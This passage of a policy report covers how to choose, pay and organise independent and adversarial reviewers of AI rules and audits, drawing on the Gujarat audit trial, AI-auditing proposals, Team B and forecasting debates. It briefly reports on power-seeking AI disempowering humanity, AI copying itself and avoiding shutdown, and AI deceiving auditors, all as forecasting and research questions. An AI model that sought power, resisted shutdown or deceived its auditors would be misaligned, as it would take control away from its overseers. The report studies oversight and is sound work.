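| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
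| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ. When the correlation ρ is 0.5, the limit is two, so three unrelated reviewers are worth more than any number from the same circle.

The formula assumes all reviewers are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Real panels are less uniform, with perhaps seven people from one circle and three from elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for reviewers of AI policy, so the table is a guide to how much correlation matters and can't be used to score an actual panel.

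Equal accuracy is the more doubtful assumption, because an outsider who doesn't understand the subject adds noise. How much noise is too much? Suppose an outsider's errors are unrelated to the panel's but have *k* times the variance. Adding the outsider to *n* insiders improves the average more than adding another insider does, as long as

*k* < 1 + 2*n*ρ.

With ten insiders and ρ = 0.5, *k* can be as high as 11, which means the outsider's typical error can be about 3.3 times an insider's. With one insider, it can be only 1.4 times as large. An outsider who is fairly ignorant of AI is therefore acceptable on a big panel but not on a panel of two.

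Reviewers also look for faults, and their findings are pooled rather than averaged. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 66% chance that at least one will spot it. If all three always notice the same things, the chance stays at 30%. An incompetent outsider does less damage here than when judgments are averaged, since missing a flaw doesn't stop anyone else from finding it. The harm comes from false alarms, which the rule's writers have to spend time answering.

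### Where to find different reviewers

Other safety-critical fields are the obvious place to look for reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues cite guidance from the US nuclear regulator on comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. An engineer used to making such comparisons would ask what an AI danger test has been compared with. They also cite forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. But a nuclear engineer or a forensic scientist probably couldn't tell whether an AI model had behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

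Firms that test ordinary computer security are closer to the subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional security auditing as mature, but outside checks on threats specific to AI, such as attacks designed to make a model misbehave, as far less developed.

Academics without company ties are often good at judging whether the evidence cited for a rule supports it. Tenure protects their jobs, though not their grants. They lack computing power and access, which puts them at a disadvantage on technical questions.

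A foreign agency can be useful when a reviewer's own government threatens its independence. The US Commerce Department removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, but it can't dismiss anyone at the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues say the institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Nine members of an international network of such bodies, including Britain's, took part in a joint evaluation of AI agents announced in July 2025. But foreign agencies need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and AI companies help pay for the British institute's alignment fund. Data laws and export controls can also block access altogether between rival countries.

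A commissioner can also let the rule's opponents nominate a reviewer. Opponents have a strong incentive to choose someone who will find the rule's weaknesses, and their choice prevents the rule's writers from giving the position to a friendly critic. The nominees will have ties too, and should declare them like everyone else. This approach works best when the opponents object for different reasons. Sacks and Hashim attacked Anthropic's October draft bill from opposite sides, so their nominees would probably miss different problems.

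Drawing names at random from a vetted list takes the choice away from the commissioner but doesn't make the list more varied. If 70% of a long list comes from one circle, all three reviewers in a draw of three will come from that circle about a third of the time. Sorting the list into groups and then drawing one name from each avoids this.

### Keeping industry experts away from the final text

In April 2025, before the UN had settled the design of its scientific panel on AI, Morse, Trager and Lall, three researchers at or linked to Oxford, suggested another way to use experts with ties. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) proposed that a central committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government write the annual report and oversee four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts of its own. Up to three members of each group could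 have ties to industry or civil society. Companies and civil-society groups would also have advisory councils, which could comment on drafts and add footnotes to the report if their members agreed unanimously.

People with inside knowledge would therefore supply facts and join the technical arguments, but they could not write the final report or make up more than a fifth of any working group. The UN instead chose a single panel of 40. At least 11 of its members (28%) work for, run or founded businesses, and they share responsibility for the whole report.

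The proposal's definition of a tie has some problems. It excludes people who currently work for a company or government, or who earn significant consulting fees from one, but it explicitly allows former employees and doesn't mention shares. Someone who left OpenAI last month with $2 million of its stock might qualify as a reviewer. Read strictly, the ban on government employees could also exclude professors at state universities in many countries, though most of them pose little risk of a conflict of interest.

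Morse and colleagues also wanted a council of 40 member states to approve the annual report, with the power to change its wording by a two-thirds vote. They thought governments would take more notice of a report they had approved. Their design would have kept companies out of the central committee but given governments power over its conclusions. The UN's final design is more independent of governments because it requires no such approval.

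### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on how to pay reviewers, though it comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, the system had safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could be barred from auditing.

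Prices were too low for many auditors to have been taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half to a new system:

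- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of a visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

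Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of these plants, but the checks found levels above the limit at 59%. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which pass and still look plausible, at 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the checks.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, while the checks found 14% there.

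Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution when someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is the best available evidence that a reviewer's independence depends more on their situation than on their character.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system.

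The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with under 10% when a plant was only slightly over. Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, benefits of $7,300.

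They tested the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who get higher pay without any checks can simply keep the money. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. And if the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor still can't afford to measure anything.

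In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* dates India's national audit rules to 29 August 2025. These rules also call for random assignment and bar auditors with personal, financial or professional links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need pooled fees, so that audited firms stop paying auditors directly. The results of the Gujarat trial support this, since it changed both how auditors were chosen and who paid them.

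### What carries over to AI

A ministry that picks and pays the reviewers of its own bill has almost the same conflict of interest as an AI company that hires its own evaluator. Either can choose a gentler reviewer next time, although people seldom think of a ministry as the party under audit. The ministry could instead ask a national academy or the legislature's research service to choose the reviewers and pay them a fee fixed in advance. The fee has to be large enough for the work, because an expert who reviews a 200-page code of practice unpaid in the evenings has much the same reason to skimp as an auditor paid only 10,000 rupees.

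Repeat checks are harder to carry over to policy review. A second team can measure the dust from a chimney again, but no instrument can measure whether a bill will prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can pay reviewers for accuracy without knowing the right answer. Paying them for each fault found would reward false alarms, and Kalkar and colleagues rule out extra pay for evaluators who discover more failures.

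Parts of a review can still be checked. A second team can rerun a test on a model, and a second economist can recalculate what a rule would cost a small firm. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work, so that they don't know which cases are tests. Before hiring anyone, a commissioner could similarly give candidates an old bill whose defects later became obvious and see who finds them.

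Random assignment also needs enough people to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the trial's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of organisations. If there are five evaluators and two lack the right skills, only three can be entered in a lottery. Rotating evaluators every year would waste months while each new one learned a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this kind of work.

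Gujarat's plants also risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity if they submitted no audit, and even so about 30% submitted none in a given year. AI companies have mostly chosen whether to let evaluators in, so a company that disliked the evaluator it was assigned could refuse the evaluation. Without a legal duty to take part, random assignment would probably not last beyond the first unfavorable report.

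### Who should pay the auditors of AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, using information the public can't see. They define four levels of assurance, with stricter independence rules at higher levels. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, as they acknowledge.

| Level | What it involves | Cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
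| 1 | A few weeks' work, relying heavily on the company's word | $300,000–600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2 | Months of work, mostly on direct evidence | $1 million or more | Waiting periods, varied income, published terms |
| 3 | Several years of access to all the company's activities | Several million dollars a year | Someone other than the company pays |
| 4 | Checks strong enough to catch elaborate deception | Several million dollars a year | Several independently chosen teams |

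They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The ban on company payment starts at the third level, which they think might be feasible in early 2027 if investment starts soon. Their levels would therefore still let companies pay for the audits that are most likely to happen.

They don't defend this as a good arrangement. They say that a rule against paying for particular results is not enough, because an auditor can still hope for future work, and they asked for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The sources of funding they suggest include insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large business customers and a levy on the industry, but they thought there was too little evidence to recommend one. By November, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading companies were still choosing and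 paying for their own evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues think that insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. (Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the idea.) The argument is good for ordinary accidents but weaker for catastrophes, since an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. An insurer that covers the first $500 million of damage has little financial reason to pay for a careful study of whether the damage might reach $50 billion.

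Kalkar and colleagues do recommend a model. Their subject is the *independent verification organisation*, a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Companies would pay for these checks without choosing who does them:

1. A designation body decides which organisations are qualified, and for which kinds of work.
2. The law makes companies pay fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale.
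3. A separately governed administrator picks an evaluator for each job, through a committee whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict.
4. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan. The committee first rejects inadequate plans, then compares the costs of the rest. It can also rotate work among qualified bidders.
5. The company may object that an evaluator has a conflict or lacks the skills, but it can't pick a replacement.
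6. The administrator pays as each stage of the work is finished, whatever the evaluator finds.

A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This is the part of the design closest to Gujarat's repeat checks.

Some industries already have to pay for oversight without choosing who does it. American public companies must fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug makers' fees have helped pay for the US government's drug reviews since 1992. Credit ratings show the risk of letting the industry choose. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that was refused a top rating could try another agency. Voluntary funding is also less secure than compulsory funding. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions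 about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

The plan has two weaknesses. The common fund would be a single payer, and its administrator would sit inside the body that grants and withdraws evaluators' licences. By the measure of funding concentration used for philanthropy, evaluators funded entirely by it would have an effective number of funders of one. A government that wanted gentler findings would have only one institution to pressure, which is a plausible worry after the dismissal of Burns. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the designation body could be non-governmental, which would help. Setting budgets for several years at a time or creating a second fund under different control would also help.

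The other weakness is that their committee would compare costs among adequate bids. Screening the plans first removes the worst bids, but evaluators could still compete by promising the least work that the committee will accept. The Gujarat trial fixed the fee so that nobody could win work by measuring less. A fixed fee for each type of evaluation would be safer.

Kalkar and colleagues' survey of eight American laws and bills lists no common fund in any of them. The strictest state law among them, in Illinois, will require large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of the companies. The law's effect will depend heavily on whether an auditor who relies on a company's fees for income counts as financially independent of it.

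Both papers also show how hard it is to find disinterested advice on this subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect work from an auditing regime. The authors also include Yoshua Bengio, Dean Ball and Rishi Bommasani, all named earlier in this report as writers or reviewers of AI rules, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the Oxford proposal. Kalkar and colleagues come from different organisations and criticise the focus on catastrophic risk. They may well be right that verification should cover everyday uses of AI, but they also work for evaluation groups that specialise in those uses. A legislator who consulted both papers would get two distinct outlooks but would hear from hardly anyone who stands to lose from more auditing.

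### Clients, shares and former employers

Where a company does pay its auditor directly, limiting the share of the auditor's income that comes from any one client can reduce the pressure on the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor working only for frontier AI companies would need at least seven clients to keep each within 15%, and ten to keep each within 10%. There are barely that many such companies, and they won't all hire the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other lines of business.

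A large firm easily passes this test but may still not be independent. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on evaluators who work inside the company. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so Anthropic's fees can hardly matter to it. But Accenture sells its customers services built on Anthropic's models, and a damning report could hurt that business. Both papers propose restricting the sale of other services to a company under audit. The rule should also cover auditors who sell the company's products to third parties.

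Shares are a problem because so many qualified people own them. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They fear that a wider ban would leave too few auditors, and note that former staff of private companies can't sell their shares at short notice. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that excludes anyone from the evaluation who owns shares in the company or whose close family does. Now that Anthropic is listed, the stricter rule is better for reviews of that company.

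Neither rule deals properly with rivals. A reviewer with shares in OpenAI could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. For a law that covers the whole industry, the commissioner should ask about shares in every affected company but ignore small amounts held through index funds, since otherwise almost anyone with a pension would have to leave.

Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and companies. If a long wait would exclude too many people, they suggest hiring a recent employee as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such tie. This suits policy reviews too. Someone who left Google DeepMind six months ago could explain how long a safety test takes without having a say in whether the law should require it. The lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues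 suggest making lead auditors sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

### How METR and other evaluators earn their money

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI models could act dangerously on their own. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated post that it had never accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations (Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*). Its funding comes from donations, apart from a small contract for technical assistance, so in effect philanthropists pay for a service that the companies would otherwise have to buy or do without. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a joint initiative of several donors. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money would help it to develop tests of AI models and to support companies and governments in running them.

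METR also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This rule is getting more expensive as those employees have become some of the richest potential donors in the field. METR can't save much on salaries either. Barnes explains that judging the companies' safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for them, so METR has to compete with the companies for staff. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how the organisation keeps its research accurate.

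The rule does not exclude everyone who profits from AI. METR's named supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic. Another is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that METR might have to criticise. These ties are much weaker than an evaluation contract, and METR names more than a dozen donors. Its list doesn't show how much each one gave, so an outsider can't use it to calculate how much METR depends on the largest.

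Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date, in *Support us*. Coefficient Giving gave the group about $26 million in the first ten months of 2026, including a general grant of $22.7 million in October. Coefficient is not among the donors that METR names. A commissioner who asked METR and Epoch AI for one reviewer each would therefore get reviewers whose employers have different main funders, which can be hard to arrange in this field.

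A company can influence evaluators even if they refuse its money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need companies' cooperation to see future models, and may feel pressure to avoid findings that could end that cooperation. After a harsh report, a company can deny access to its next model even to an evaluator funded entirely by donations.

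## Setting up an adversarial review

If a commissioner sends an independent, well-paid reviewer a 200-page bill and asks for "comments", the reviewer will usually return mostly sensible ones, few of which seriously challenge the bill. In an *adversarial review*, the commissioner assigns certain people to find the strongest case against the text, and its drafters have to answer them.

### Five ways to organise the critics

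| Form | Who chooses the critics | What they produce | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The group gives one of its members the role | Objections during a meeting | Everyone knows the critic may not mean it |
| Separate critical team | A senior official or an outside board | A rival report | The choice of members settles the conclusion |
| Commissioned sceptics | The commissioner | Signed reviews, ideally with the author's replies | The author reads them and changes nothing |
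| Adversarial collaboration | Each side, or a neutral organiser | A joint study or statement | It takes months and may end without agreement |
| Prize for the best objection | The critics choose themselves | Many essays of uneven quality | The sponsor rewards objections it can live with |

The devil's advocate is the easiest of these to arrange and probably the weakest. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested the role in experiments published in 2001. Small groups discussed a problem while one member argued against the majority, either sincerely or because the experimenters had assigned the role. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more and better ideas than did any of three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. In a related experiment, people who had faced an assigned advocate tended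 to think up new arguments for what they already believed.

These were laboratory discussions, and the researchers assessed people's ideas rather than mistakes found in a legal text. An assigned critic may also be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. But a commissioner who can find someone who really doubts the rule should ask that person first.

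Sincere critics can still produce a bad review, as the CIA found in 1976. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. The board had some grounds, since the agency's estimates in the 1960s had fallen short of the number of missiles the Soviets went on to build. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let outside panels, known as Team B, work from the same secret information as the agency's analysts. Two panels covered technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet aims. In its report, this panel openly described its members as people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat".

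The panel on Soviet aims reached a grimmer conclusion. Some of its criticism was fair, such as that the analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But it also treated a lack of evidence as a sign of danger. It had no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might already have deployed such a system unnoticed. It projected that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. The two technical panels caused much less controversy.

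A second outside panel of people who thought the CIA was too alarmed would have cost little. The same applies to reviews of AI bills. If every reviewer already thinks a bill is too weak, the commissioner can predict what the report will conclude.

Prizes avoid this problem by letting critics select themselves. In 2022 a contest for criticism of effective altruism drew more than 300 entries. One of its two top prizes, worth $20,000, went to Jennifer Lin's review of an Open Philanthropy report on when transformative AI might arrive. The next year Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 in prizes for essays that challenged its views on AI, and most winners argued that it was too worried. The judges stressed that they did not agree with everything they rewarded.

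This is a good sign, but the sponsor still decides what counts as a strong objection, and few people outside its circle hear about the contest. The funding can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI, then collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. A prize for criticizing a bill would work best if it focused on one narrow claim that someone can refute with evidence.

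### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

The best public example of commissioned reviews in AI is the set of reviews of a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He argued that power-seeking AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the argument into six claims, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

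Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviews are public, and another reviewer, an academic economist, declined to publish. In 2023 the organisation also paid for reviews by 21 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with theirs and with those of two reviewers who disagreed strongly: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", and the philosopher David Thorstad. All figures are percentages.

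| Claim | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and understands the world well enough to seek power | 65 | 77 | 75 | 80 |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40 | 75 | 0.1 | 58 |
| Some systems in use seek power in very harmful ways | 65 | 90 | 30 | 25 |
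| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40 | 95 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 98 | 98 | 40 |
| Overall estimate | 5 | 65 | 0.00002 | 1 |

(Some overall estimates differ from the product of the six numbers. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, for example, and the superforecasters' figures are group results.)

The 12 reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of nearly four million. The median was about 3%, the arithmetic mean about 17% and the geometric mean about 1%. Nobody should average estimates this far apart, because someone who wanted "the experts' estimate" could choose a number to suit almost any policy.

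The six separate numbers are more useful because they show where the reviewers disagree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agreed about when the technology would be feasible. Kokotajlo's probability was 750 times Thorstad's on the difficulty of building safe systems and 190 times Thorstad's on permanent disempowerment. The other four claims together account for a factor of only about 14. Another study of when powerful AI will arrive would do almost nothing to narrow the gap between these two reviewers' estimates.

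A single percentage also doesn't show how much of it is guesswork. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die. If one side certainly has a star and three more might have one, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. Reviewers could give a range like this for each claim, which could show whether Thorstad's 0.1% is a firm conviction or a loose guess.

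The written exchanges narrowed some disagreements. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that rival AI systems and human institutions would keep a dangerous system in check, as competition already restrains countries and companies. Carlsmith replied that this doesn't follow, because humans also hold one another in check, yet chimpanzees still have little power in a world run by humans. He thought the real disagreement was whether people could stay competitive with such systems without having learned to make them safe. That question is narrower than whether AI will take over, and it suggests research topics, such as how well ordinary software can defend against an advanced AI's attacks.

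Reviewers Eli Lifland and Nate Soares objected that Carlsmith had listed the steps needed for a catastrophe rather than the steps needed to avoid one. Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps tends to produce a small number, so listing the steps to catastrophe favours a low estimate of risk, while listing the steps to avoid it favours a high one. A commissioner who asks only for probabilities on the drafters' list of claims would miss this objection, so the questionnaire also needs to let reviewers challenge the list itself.

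Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% within about a year. The superforecasters' much lower figure barely changed his mind. He wrote that their arguments had not persuaded him, and that he did not know how much to trust their record on questions decades ahead. He may be right, but an author who judges his own critics will often find them unpersuasive.

Open Philanthropy employed the author, chose the reviewers and funded the Oxford institute where Thorstad worked, so the review was not independent by the standards of the earlier sections. Thorstad still gave an estimate 250,000 times lower than the author's. In his review, he asked for a better argument that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power. He later examined the leading arguments in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) and found that none of them supports a version of this claim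 as strong as the case for catastrophe requires.

### Two months of argument between worried experts and sceptics

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change each side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024.

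The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had earlier put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where paired participants had to summarise each other's views before suggesting *cruxes*. A crux was a question whose answer would change people's forecasts and would usually be known by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes and tested the most promising.

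| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The debate caused little of even the small change in forecasts. Six worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another made a change only to fix a typing error.

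Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups also expected very different speeds of change. The median worried participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic thought it would do so by 2450.

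Whether a participant's peers changed their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups. Updating on this could be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind may mean new evidence has appeared, but it can also lead to correlated errors.

The study favoured the worried side in some ways. Open Philanthropy paid for it and recommended many of the worried participants. The organisers asked the sceptics to prepare by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the worried participants. If these things affected the result, they should have made the sceptics more concerned, but the sceptics' views hardly changed.

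Other groups have had similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which neither side moved much after four months of discussion, even with incentives to share the best arguments. Track records haven't settled the disagreement either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute) found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups can also be wrong in the same direction. The experts had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

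*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration in other fields. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory held under different conditions. That last result would be useful for a bill, because a drafter can write the conditions into the text.

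People who disagree about the size of a danger may still agree about a rule. Several sceptics in the 2023 study said even a 1% risk was alarmingly high, and one thought a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same policy. A review of a bill should therefore ask participants about the bill without first asking them to settle how large the danger is, because they may never get past that question.

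### What the authors of rival forecasts agreed on

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", expect AI to transform the world once it automates AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expect change at roughly the pace of electricity or the internet. The two camps debated several times in 2025 without converging much. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the first camp, called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

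In July 2025 Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown's CSET with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher at Anthropic. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

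It lists 11 points of agreement, several of which bear on AI rules. Both sides wanted independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also agreed that secret, rapid improvement of AI inside a company would be dangerous, although only one side thought such rapid improvement likely.

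Some of the agreement comes from careful definitions. All five authors agreed that the world would not be normal if "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches the best people at virtually everything, arrived within a decade. The three AI 2027 authors thought it probably would arrive by then, and the other two did not expect it to. The five also can't represent everyone with an interest in a bill. None of them speaks for start-ups or venture capitalists, so a legislator can't use the statement to judge what David Sacks's allies would accept. But someone drafting an audit clause can cite it as evidence that the clause doesn't depend on a belief in imminent superintelligence.

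Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined CRUX, a wider group of researchers who run tests together despite their different expectations. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) introduced the project, which had 17 members from universities, government, industry and non-profits. For one CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The papers' original authors graded the results and clearly rejected both.

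The study's methods are worth copying in a policy review. Eleven people said in a survey what they expected, so their predictions could be checked against the results. Nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents completed all the engineering without human help. The core team disclosed that some of its members were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design. It also reported that the co-authors disagreed about why the agents had failed.

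Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model and planned to repeat the work with newer ones. Still, their dispute now includes a test they can rerun, which the 2023 forecasters lacked.

Some disagreements about rules can't be tested. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for theoretical disputes and draws on examples from fields including philosophy and ecology. A commissioner with very little time could instead map arguments people have already made in public. *Why They Disagree* (2025) did this with interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and concluded that disputes about AI risk are mostly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. Such a map is quick to make, but it covers only people prominent enough to be interviewed and doesn't test whether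 their arguments are sound.

### Reviewing a bill claim by claim

For a draft bill, commissioned sceptics are usually the best choice, with some techniques borrowed from adversarial collaboration. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The drafters write out the claims that each important provision rests on. An opponent checks the list and adds any that are missing.
2. The commissioner marks the claims whose failure would sink the provision. A good test is to ask the bill's sponsor, "Would you still vote for this clause if the claim were false?"
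3. The commissioner assigns each of these claims to someone who already doubts it, and includes critics who think the rule too strict as well as critics who think it too weak.
4. Each critic writes a short objection and says what evidence would answer it.
5. The drafters reply in writing, and the critic gets one more turn.
6. The commissioner publishes the objections and replies together.
7. A log records what changed in the text, what did not and why.

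The 10²⁵-operation threshold in Anthropic's October draft is a good provision to practise on. The claims and objections below are examples of what an adversarial review might contain.

| Claim | If the claim is false | Who might doubt it | Sample objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models below the threshold can't cause a catastrophe | The provision sinks | A researcher who makes small models more capable | A small model can learn many of a large model's abilities from its answers |
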